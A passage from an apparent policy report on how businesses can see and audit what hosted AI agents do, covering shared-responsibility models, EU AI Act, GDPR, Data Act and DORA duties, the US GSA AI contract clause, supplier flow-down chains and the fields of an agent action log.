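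Backslash Security, a security company, reads this as a shared-responsibility model with "clear ownership" of each layer. But Anthropic names no owner for any of the four components, and the harness would be hard to assign. Anthropic describes the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and a retailer may write many of those. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word for the surrounding software as well as its configuration, and the vendor of a hosted agent runs that software. If the refund agent pays $600 for a $60 kettle, "the harness failed" could mean that the retailer forgot to set a limit or that the vendor's software didn't enforce one.

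Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application connects it to users and data, and the usage layer covers how people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so the division of duties between Microsoft and the customer depends on the type of service, as it does in the cloud. Microsoft recommends that businesses start with finished products because they require the least expertise. That is sensible advice for a small business, but finished products also tend to let the customer see the least.

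Microsoft has since published a separate model for AI agents. SoftwareOne describes a related approach in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. By its account, Microsoft provides the means to observe and audit agents, while the business sets an agent's authority and is responsible for the outcomes of what it does under that authority. SoftwareOne advises businesses not to treat this division as settled. Under CoSAI's scheme, by contrast, the vendor side would be responsible for much of an autonomous agent's behavior.

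### Does the analogy hold?

The main objection is that cloud software does what its settings specify, while an agent chooses its own actions. If a customer makes a storage folder public, the folder stays public, and anyone who inspects the setting can see whose mistake it was. But agents can fail in ways that no single component causes.

Suppose a shopper buys a kettle, a toaster and a coffee maker as a $240 set, and only the $60 kettle arrives cracked. The retailer's policy allows refunds on "damaged goods" and doesn't mention sets. The agent decides that the set is the damaged item and refunds all $240. The model's reading is defensible, the harness carried out the call correctly, and the payment processor paid what the agent requested. A different model might have refunded only $60, and so might the same model if the policy had included one more sentence. The $240 refund therefore can't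 be traced to a failure in any one layer.

Anthropic acknowledges that behavior depends on all four components working together. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft has reworked its AI standard, and that oversight increasingly has to cover the interactions between models, tools, data and people. Someone therefore has to be accountable for how the components work together, in addition to the party accountable for each one.

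Defenders of the cloud model can reply that it divides tasks, and that tasks can be divided even when the causes of a failure can't be separated. Only the retailer can decide how to treat sets, and only the vendor can record everything its harness does. The Storm-0558 intrusion also involved both provider and customer, since Microsoft was at fault and a customer discovered the intrusion. Nobody concluded from it that the division of duties was useless, and the remedy was to let customers see more.

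On this view, an agent's freedom to choose strengthens the case for telemetry. A retailer could learn a lot about a storage service by checking its settings once, but no check before launch will reveal every way an agent might interpret a refund policy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* similarly says that organizations need to see what their systems are doing and intervene when necessary, as well as assess them before deployment.

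The reply is a convincing argument for keeping records, but an agent's records may be harder to use than the State Department's were. The department's alert compared each program's access to mailboxes with a normal pattern. An agent that handles similar refunds in different ways has a less stable pattern, so unusual steps are a weaker sign of trouble. The retailer might do better to check results against fixed rules, for instance by flagging any refund larger than the price of the damaged item.

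A perfect log could show that the agent read the current policy and treated the set as one item, so the retailer would know what to fix. But it wouldn't settle who should bear the extra $180. That depends on whether the vendor should have built a more cautious agent or the retailer should have written a clearer policy, which is a question for their contract or the law.

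## What do current laws require vendors to give their customers?

The law gives a customer like the kettle retailer very few rights to see what an AI agent does. The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating such a right, but most of its disclosure duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and handling refunds isn't a high-risk use. Laws on personal data, cloud services and finance also cover ordinary agents. They sometimes give the customer more than the AI Act does, although legislators wrote them for other products.

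The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents fall under the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, though the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. The Act covers customers in the EU and vendors that sell there, wherever they are based, so it would apply to a retailer in Dublin and its American vendor.

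### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Most business agents could qualify only through Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that Annex III names eight broad areas, such as employment and law enforcement, but that only the specific uses listed within each area count. The table applies the list to jobs that a retailer might give an agent.

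| Task | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a cracked kettle | No | Customer service is not on the list |
| Screen job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Decide whether a shopper can afford to pay in installments | Yes | Judging a person's creditworthiness is on the list |
| Check the credit of a company that buys wholesale | No | The credit entry covers people, not companies |
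| Book interviews with applicants whom a recruiter has chosen | Probably not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, unless the system profiles people |

An agent that screens applicants is high-risk even if a manager approves every rejection, because the European Commission bases the classification on the system's purpose. A vendor also can't avoid this classification by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent reads applications, another scores them and a third writes the rejections, the draft treats them as a single system.

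General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent can screen job applicants and issue refunds. Under the draft, the classification depends on how the vendor presents the product. If the vendor markets an agent for almost any business task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows the agent sorting job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a demanding standard for vendors.

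On this reading, the Dublin retailer might benefit even if it only uses such an agent for refunds, since the vendor's product as a whole would be high-risk. But this gives vendors a reason to narrow their marketing. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What a high-risk vendor has to provide

Suppose the retailer uses a vendor's agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, sets out what the vendor would have to give the retailer.

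Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and help both the vendor and the customer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs have to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A hiring agent's log only has to make the system traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". A vendor could argue that one entry per applicant is enough, while the retailer might want every tool call logged.

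Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, the measures for human oversight and any changes the vendor has planned in advance. "Where relevant", the instructions must also describe how the customer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The retailer would therefore know much more about the hiring agent before using it than it could learn about most agents today. But the instructions describe how the system should behave in general, so the retailer would still need the log to find out why the agent rejected a particular applicant.

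### Logs "under their control"

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires customers to keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19 imposes the same duty on vendors, with the same qualification. A customer that runs the agent itself therefore has to keep the logs, but when the vendor hosts the agent, the duty usually falls on the vendor and the customer may have nothing to keep. Neither article requires the vendor to give the customer a copy.

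If the agent rejects an applicant on March 1 and the applicant complains on October 1, the vendor may already have deleted the log. The rule also gives retailers a reason not to ask for their logs, because a retailer that exports them takes on a duty to store them.

Article 21 of the Act requires a vendor to give a competent authority access to the logs the vendor controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The Act has no similar provision for customers, which suggests that legislators did not intend to give them a general right of access.

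Customers can still argue for an implied right. Article 26 requires the customer to monitor the system and to suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. Article 12 requires logs that support this monitoring, and Article 14 requires vendors to enable the customer's staff to monitor the system's operation and notice anomalies. A retailer can hardly do any of this if it sees only a list of rejected names. However, the customer has to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the vendor writes, and the vendor could offer a dashboard with alerts instead of the full log. The retailer therefore seems to have a good claim to some continuing view of the agent's work, and a weaker claim to the full log. No court has had to decide this, because the duties do not yet apply.

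A customer whose vendor doesn't help will be able to complain to a regulator. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act this summer, generally gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over systems whose vendor also developed the model. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's workspace agents, while national authorities would supervise HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models. The AI Office can order a vendor to explain its system and retain data. This might get the retailer's problem fixed, but the retailer might not see the evidence the regulator obtains.

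### Documents from further up the supply chain

Article 25 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The amended text explicitly includes suppliers of AI models and sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break the rule. But the information goes from the model developer to the vendor, so the retailer benefits only indirectly.

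The retailer could get more information and access if it became the provider. This happens when a business puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. If the retailer set its refund agent to sort job applications, it would take over the provider's legal duties. The original vendor would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the retailer targeted access for testing.

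The vendor owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The draft guidelines already encourage vendors to exclude high-risk uses, because that keeps their products out of the high-risk class. A retailer that ignored such an exclusion would have a provider's duties without any right to the information needed to carry them out.

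Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build AI systems on them, whatever the level of risk. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, and include details of such things as its acceptable uses, input and output formats and training data. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

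HubSpot is entitled to this documentation from OpenAI, but a retailer that only uses Breeze is not. A retailer that builds its own agent on Anthropic's platform and puts it into service under its own name should count as the agent's provider, and so be entitled to the model's documentation. The law therefore entitles customers that build agents to more information than customers that buy finished ones. Even for builders, the documentation describes the model and contains no record of any run.

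### When the AI Act's duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Nine days before the first deadline, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and EU countries were slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess AI systems.

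The delay left most of the customer's entitlements intact. The regulation did not amend Articles 12, 13, 19, 26 or 53, and its changes to Article 25 mostly strengthened the duties to share information. But for AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product law already provides equal protection. These could include the rules on logs and instructions.

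Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Customers of existing agents may have to wait beyond 2027. The high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 either way. If a vendor launched its hiring agent in 2026 and never redesigned it, the retailer might never receive the Article 13 instructions.

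It is unclear how often this will happen, because hosted agents change often. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on the closely related idea of a "substantial modification". If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, most hosted agents will probably come under the Act soon after the duties start.

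### EU laws that apply to ordinary agents

The refund agent handles shoppers' names, addresses and purchases, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to it. The retailer is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is normally its "processor". Under Article 28, their contract must require the vendor to provide all the information needed to show that it is meeting its duties as a processor. The vendor must also allow audits, including inspections, by the retailer or an auditor the retailer appoints.

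Article 28 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives an ordinary customer a stronger right than anything in the AI Act. But it covers data protection, not the quality of the agent's work. If the agent emailed one shopper's address to another, the retailer could reasonably demand records of which data the agent read and where it sent them. Article 28 would be much less help if the agent misread the refund policy and refunded $240 for a $60 kettle.

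The retailer may be able to get more when shoppers use their right to see their personal data. Shoppers can ask the retailer for a copy of this data, and the vendor must help the retailer respond, as far as possible. A run log that contains a shopper's name and complaint is at least partly that shopper's personal data, so the retailer could obtain some of the log each time a shopper makes a request.

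People can also demand an explanation of a significant decision made entirely by a machine. A phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A wrongly refused $60 refund is probably too minor to qualify, but an automatic rejection for a job could well qualify. The retailer would then owe the applicant an explanation, which it might be unable to give without the vendor's help.

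Article 28 also covers the vendor's own suppliers. The vendor needs the retailer's authorization to pass personal data to another processor, and must impose the same data protection duties on that company through what lawyers call a flow-down clause. Even with general authorization to use other processors, the vendor must tell the retailer about any change in which processors it uses and give it a chance to object. The vendor would normally have to give notice if it switched to another model developer, but not if it adopted a new version from the same developer.

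The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move to another provider and take their data with them. It covers software used over the internet, so it probably covers most hosted agents. Customers can take their inputs and outputs and the metadata generated by their use of the service, except anything protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. The contract must list the data they can export and give them at least 30 days after the move to retrieve it.

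It's debatable whether this right covers action logs. A record that the agent read order 5512 and paid $60 looks like metadata from the retailer's use of the service. The vendor's standing instructions for the agent look more like a trade secret, and the model's plans could count as either. The right is also designed for customers leaving a vendor, so it's poorly suited to checking an agent every week. Its main value may be to stop a vendor from keeping a departing customer's records.

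Vendors must give the most to banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, sets out what these firms' contracts with technology suppliers must include. Under Article 30, every contract must describe the service and guarantee that the firm can recover its data when the contract ends. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also give the firm the right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously, with unrestricted access, inspection and audit, and require the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service.

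A bank whose hosted agent approves payments could therefore insist on inspecting the vendor's records of the agent's runs. It would have a weaker claim to the records of an agent that books meeting rooms, because that agent's failure wouldn't threaten the bank's business.

Unlike the AI Act, DORA places the duty on the customer. A bank that signs a contract without audit rights breaks the law, so a vendor that wants banks as customers has to grant those rights. Because every competing bank has to demand the same terms, a small bank has bargaining power that a florist lacks. But if the vendor refuses, the bank may have to give up a useful agent.

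### Outside the EU

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers must give businesses that use these systems documentation of each system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. These requirements resemble Article 13 of the AI Act and will apply 11 months earlier. Like Article 13, the law covers the hiring agent but not the refund agent, and it doesn't give the customer a right to the log of each run.

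In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies issued joint guidance for US banks on managing the risks of outside vendors. Unlike the EU's DORA, the guidance does not have the force of law, and it gives a bank no claim against a vendor. It recommends that banks consider negotiating rights to audit the vendor, receive timely information and hear about significant changes. The agencies accept that some banks have little negotiating power, and advise those banks to understand the resulting risks and consider other vendors. Examiners can still criticize a bank for managing a vendor badly, which gives it some reason to press for better terms.

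Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises businesses to limit what their agents can access, keep people accountable for them, monitor them after launch, and divide responsibilities clearly with vendors and other outside parties. The framework is voluntary, so a Singaporean retailer could cite it in negotiations but could not use it to compel a vendor to hand over a log.

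Technical standards, such as a common log format, may eventually make it easier for vendors to share records and for customers to read them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers agents' security and identity and how they work with other systems. But NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, so they would not on their own entitle a customer to the records.

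The table sets out what each measure gives the customer as of December 2026.

| Law or guidance | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | A high-risk system that can keep logs, with instructions that explain how to collect and read them where relevant | Binding from December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | At least six months' storage by whichever side controls the logs, but no express right to the vendor's copy | Same dates |
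| AI Act, Article 25 | Documentation and technical access if the customer becomes the provider, unless the vendor has ruled out high-risk use | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of the model, if the customer builds its own AI system on it | Binding since August 2, 2025; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Information and audits on the vendor's handling of personal data | Binding since May 25, 2018 |
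| Data Act | Export of the customer's data, possibly including some logs, when it changes provider | Binding since September 12, 2025 |
| DORA, Article 30 | For financial firms, contracts with rights to monitor, inspect and audit suppliers of critical or important functions | Binding since January 17, 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Documentation and instructions for systems that influence important decisions about people | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
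| US bank guidance (2023) | A list of contract terms for banks to consider | Not binding |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework (2026) | Advice on monitoring agents and dividing duties with vendors | Voluntary |

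## What can customers obtain by contract?

A customer with no legal right to its agent's records can still get one by contract if the vendor agrees. Most customers probably accept the vendor's standard terms without asking for one.

### What standard terms offer

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) describe these terms from the perspective of companies that have to accept them. The Coalition's members sell commercial products and services to the US government, and many rely on another company's model. According to the Coalition, the major model developers sell on standard terms that they don't negotiate, and they don't certify to individual customers that they meet a particular requirement. Its members often learn about model changes only if the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition was asking the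 government for lighter duties, so it had a reason to stress how little its members can obtain. But Clifford Chance also thinks that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate.

Customers mostly get logs as a product feature, such as OpenAI's exports of run records. Unless the contract also promises these records, the vendor can presumably change what they contain or which plans include them.

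Developers usually announce when they will retire a model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a post on a technology management blog, gives a recent example. On September 30, Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, 61 days later. A business that calls the model directly could plan around that date, but a retailer that bought a finished agent built on Sonnet 4.5 would depend on its vendor to pass on the news.

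Vendors that process personal data for European customers must tell those customers about breaches of that data, so their contracts normally promise to do so. The vendor could stay silent about errors that don't breach personal data, such as an agent refunding $240 for a $60 kettle. Customers can often get an outside auditor's report or a security certificate instead of an inspection.

Special terms can also lose their value when the product changes. For example, a business that negotiated zero data retention with Anthropic may now have to give it up to use the most capable models.

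### What the US government asked for

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the contracts that many US federal agencies use to buy goods and services. It has spent most of 2026 drafting a clause for AI purchases (552.239-7001). The clause is probably the clearest test so far of what a powerful customer can get.

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It required AI systems that worked in several steps to summarize those steps and their decision points in an audit trail. They also had to explain their routing decisions (which model handled which request) and cite the documents they had used, with direct links and relevant excerpts. A retailer with these rights could have seen that the agent consulted the refund policy before paying for the cracked kettle, and read the passage it relied on.

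Under the draft, the contractor (the company that signs the contract with the government) had to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It also had to send daily updates until the incident was resolved and preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The first report had to cover what the contractor knew about the data affected, the steps taken so far and the measures that would prevent a repeat. The law firm Crowell calls these requirements aggressive in *AI for Government* (2026). It also notes that FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, already gives cloud providers only one hour to report an incident.

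Before replacing a model, the contractor had to use "reasonable effort" to give the government access to the old and new models together, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If the contractor found that a change had weakened the safeguards or made the output less accurate or more biased, it had seven days to report this. It also had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a supplier of the AI system.

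The government could at any time run its own automated tests on the system its staff used, and the contractor had to supply the tools. Whenever someone at the vendor looked at government data, the vendor had to log the reason and let the government see the log. Few of the product features described above would give a business customer as much information.

The draft also contained demands that had little to do with visibility. GSA wanted a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the draft barred the system from refusing tasks on the basis of the vendor's own policies. It also banned foreign AI components and required the system to be politically neutral. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others later raised objections, and their main complaints included the neutrality requirement and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully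 calmed industry concerns, comments show*, FedScoop). The industry's resistance to the clause is therefore weak evidence of how vendors feel about sharing logs.

### What GSA got

GSA had planned to add the clause to its largest group of contracts in the spring. According to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the agency held the clause back and extended the comment period by two weeks. GSA published a second draft on June 17 with a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until August 3.

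The June draft kept the 72-hour deadline, the daily updates and the 90 days of preserved logs, but it dropped the words "confirmed or suspected". It also extended the 30-day notice requirement to any planned material change to the service, including a new model. According to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors no longer had to disclose source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trade secrets.

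Some of the June terms gave the government less than the March draft, which had given contractors 30 days after winning a contract to name the AI systems they used. The new default is 120 days after work begins, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, a summary by another law firm. So an agency could use an agent for almost four months before learning which model it ran on. The June draft also called for audit logs that tracked the processing of government data without capturing the data itself. Such logs protect privacy, but they might show that an agent had opened a refund policy without showing what the policy said.

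GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. It used a class deviation, which lets it change its buying rules before a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop). The clause took effect on October 19. Contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, can also add it to existing contracts. The text may change again, because the upcoming formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

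| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except common products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including agents |
| The agent's steps | Summaries of steps, routing decisions with reasons, sources with links and excerpts | Some disclosure of intermediate steps | Summaries of recorded actions, routing decisions, sources and access by human reviewers |
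| Replacing a model | Reasonable effort to give 30 days' access to both models (15 for minor versions) | 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model; reasonable efforts on new versions | Same access periods as in March; if another company retires the model, notice within five business days of hearing about it |
| Weaker safeguards or performance | Notice within 7 days of identifying the change | Same | Same, for material changes |
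| Breaches of the clause | No separate notice | Notice of any known breach within 72 hours | Notice of a material breach within 72 hours |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate flow-down clauses for four roles | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for breaking the neutrality rules (March and June) or for cause (final) | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

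GSA gave up a good deal of control over the AI but kept most of what it had asked to see. It dropped the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on foreign components by June, and most of the neutrality rules by September. It kept the summaries, the access periods and the seven-day notice. The final clause also gives the government more power to stop an agent. The June draft let it suspend an AI system until the contractor fixed a performance problem, while the final clause lets it suspend one at any time.

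But several of the surviving terms are weaker than they look, partly because GSA accepted promises of effort where it had first asked for results. The contractor only has to make reasonable efforts to provide access to a new model, so Zava does not read the clause as a guarantee. The summary of an agent's steps covers only what the system performs and records. If the product can't produce such a summary when the contract starts, the contractor can offer an interim method while it makes its best efforts to build one. The contractor also only has to make its best efforts to provide the tools for the government's tests.

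The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says that the clause overrides any of the vendor's terms of service that conflict with it, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button. A small business such as a florist could not impose such a clause on a vendor.

It is too early to tell whether vendors will turn down government work because of the clause. A second FedScoop article, Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, reported that several critics of the drafts were relieved, mostly because GSA had cut the neutrality rules. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but still thought parts of the clause could keep companies out of the government market. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the draft, did not comment on the final version.

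### Can a contractor promise what it doesn't control?

The industry's main objection was that the government was asking contractors for information held by model developers. Most contractors configure or resell another company's model, and the Coalition argued that they can't report what the developer won't tell them. The June draft required 30 days' notice before a material change to the model, but a developer might give the contractor no warning. The draft also entitled the government to documents on the model's decision-making and known biases, many of which only the developer holds. The software industry group BSA similarly objected that contractors can't make requirements "flow up" to model developers.

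This is a good objection to an absolute duty to report things that only the developer knows. A contractor can't give 30 days' notice of a change that it discovers the day it happens. The final clause largely allows for this. If another company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

The objection is much weaker for action logs. Whoever runs the harness can record every tool call without the model developer's help, and the Coalition accepts that an integrator can document its own prompts, check how its system retrieves documents and sample the output. It asked GSA to drop the logging duty for contractors whose staff only use AI tools, because every employee would otherwise have to log every use. That seems reasonable for a consultant who asks a chatbot to edit a report, but it would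 be a poor argument for exempting the vendor of a refund agent, whose software can log each payment automatically.

The Coalition suggested that contractors should be able to rely on documents that developers already publish, such as SOC 2 reports and security certifications. An agency could learn from these that the developer protects its servers, but not that last week's update made the model worse at reading policies. The Coalition also opposed a ban on charging extra for data exports, because somebody has to pay for the work. That is a reasonable objection for custom exports, but for ordinary logs, the Storm-0558 attack showed the danger of charging extra for security records that most customers then decline to buy.

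A contractor's lack of power over developers also results partly from its own choice of model. If agencies prefer contractors that can promise notice of changes, contractors have a reason to favor developers that provide it. But there are only a few leading developers, and if all of them refused, as they might, contractors would be penalized under the duty without any information being produced.

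The Coalition also suggested that, in that case, GSA could negotiate directly with the leading model developers and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts, from which contractors could choose. This looks like the most promising suggestion in its comments, because the strongest buyer would be negotiating with the companies that hold the information. Private customers might also benefit if developers found it easier to offer everyone the same notice, though GSA could not require that.

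### A chain of three suppliers

Suppose the kettle retailer hires an integrator to set up its refund agent. The integrator uses an agent vendor's platform, and the vendor calls a model developer's model. The retailer has signed only one of the three contracts, the one with the integrator.

A flow-down clause tries to connect the contracts between these companies. The retailer's contract requires the integrator to report, for example, any change that weakens the agent's safeguards, and to put the same duty into its contract with the vendor. The vendor then has to put it into its contract with the developer. If the developer discovers that an update has made its model easier to trick with forged emails, it tells the vendor, which tells the integrator, which tells the retailer.

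Each company that passes on a notice adds delay. If every contract gives a company 72 hours to report a problem after learning of it, the retailer may find out nine days after the developer does. To find out within 72 hours, it would need each contract to allow only 24. Notice of a model's retirement is delayed in the same way. If the developer gives 61 days' notice, and the vendor and the integrator each take five business days to pass it on, the retailer has about 47 days left. If the developer gives only 30 days, the retailer has about 16.

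GSA's June draft applied the idea to four roles. As Crowell describes them, the developer trains the model or makes it available, the operator hosts it, the integrator adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider delivers the finished product. Each role had its own flow-down clause, so a company with several roles needed a clause for each. OpenAI would probably have filled all four roles for its workspace agents. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the requirements would have applied even to companies that had no contract with the government.

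The chain can break in several places. The developer may refuse to sign, which the Coalition says is the normal response. The law firm Jenner's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* also points out that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract. If the integrator downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can use, it may have nobody to sign with. The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of such models.

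Small suppliers may struggle to comply even when every party has signed the contract. In its summary of the March draft, GovWin warned that a small business building on a commercial AI platform might find it hard to keep up with the required notices because these platforms change often. An integrator with five employees, for example, could spend much of its week working out which of a developer's updates were "material".

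The final clause drops the four roles. According to Wiley, contractors must pass its requirements on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, and "subcontractor" now means a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. This is close to what Nvidia had asked for. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", Will reports.

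That rule makes sense for privacy but works poorly for model changes. A developer whose model ran only on Amazon's Bedrock service, where developers don't see customers' prompts or outputs, would seem to fall outside the definition. Yet it would still decide when to alter or retire the model and would be the first to know if a new version had weaker safeguards.

Even an unbroken chain of contracts gives the retailer only a limited remedy. If the developer says nothing, the retailer can usually sue only the integrator. It might recover money up to the contract's cap, but the integrator can't hand over information it never received. A retailer with enough leverage could therefore ask for a short agreement directly with the developer. Zava suggests a more modest step: asking to see the developer's original notice alongside the contractor's proposed dates for moving to a new model, so that the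 retailer can tell how much of the delay was the contractor's fault.

### Model clauses for European public buyers

Public bodies in the EU can start from model contractual clauses for AI, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. They deal only with matters specific to AI, so a buyer attaches them to an ordinary contract that covers things like price and liability.

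The full version of the model clauses turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer. A contract can also add rights that the Act leaves out. The model clauses cover record-keeping and audits, and they require the supplier to help explain individual results. If a city used an agent to screen applications for housing aid, the supplier would have to help the city identify the main factors behind a rejection and the changes that would have led to a different result. GSA's summaries would show which steps the agent took, which is useful but doesn't tell applicants why they were rejected.

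The European model clauses are voluntary, so a city still has to persuade the vendor to sign them, and a vendor that dislikes them can hope that the next city won't ask for them. GSA's officials, by contrast, must use their clause in the contracts it covers, so a vendor that wants the business knows that every competitor faces the same terms. The European clauses probably help a small public buyer mainly by saving it the cost of having a lawyer write its own. A private company could use the wording too.

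### What a small customer can do

Law firms generally advise customers to write visibility into the agent's actions into the contract, and the records that Mayer Brown lists would cover most of what the kettle retailer needs to reconstruct a refund. But a florist will get the vendor's standard terms, so it has most of its influence before signing, when it chooses a vendor.

Zava recommends testing each right during the trial period, and customers can do much of this without negotiating. The florist could run ten refunds through the agent, download the records and check what is missing. If the log doesn't show which policy the agent read, a promise of "full auditability" on the vendor's website means little. Zava also advises customers to list every model their products depend on and look up its retirement date on the developer's public page. This takes about an hour if the vendor will disclose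 which model it uses.

A small customer can also look for vendors that sell to the US government and ask whether their ordinary product includes the step summaries they build for federal agencies. Trade associations and the online platforms on which small shops sell could negotiate for many shops at once, and a vendor might listen to them even if it ignores individual shops.

Short contracts also help. A customer that pays monthly can leave if the vendor removes a log or swaps the model without warning, while one that has prepaid three years for a discount has given up most of its leverage. Before relying on this, the customer should make sure it can export its records when it leaves.

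Some protections don't need the vendor's agreement. The retailer can give the agent its own database account, so that the retailer can tell the agent's reads from those of its staff in the logs. If its payment processor allows it, the retailer can also cap each of the agent's refunds at, say, $100. With that cap, the agent could still have misread the policy on the $240 set, but the payment would have failed and a clerk would have had to look at the refund.

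## What should an action log contain, and can the customer trust it?

A $100 cap limits what a bad refund can cost, but the retailer needs a log to find out why the agent issued it. The AI Act doesn't specify what a log should contain, even for most high-risk systems, so the contents are mostly open to debate. A reasonable test for each field is whether someone investigating a mistake would need it. The table applies this test to the refund agent and compares the result with CoSAI's list of what an agent's telemetry should cover.

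| Field | What the retailer can find out from it | On CoSAI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | Which actions belong to the same refund | Yes, as session context |
| Agent and its version | Which agent acted, and under which instructions | Identity only |
| Requester | Which person, email or schedule started the run | Not explicitly |
| Authority | Which account and permissions the agent used | Not explicitly |
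| Model version | Whether a new model handled this run | No |
| Tool call with parameters | What the agent asked for, such as $60 to a particular shopper | Yes |
| Result | What the tool returned or did | No |
| Approval | Who allowed the action, or which rule let it through | Only human overrides |
| Time | The order of events, and how they line up with other records | Not explicitly |

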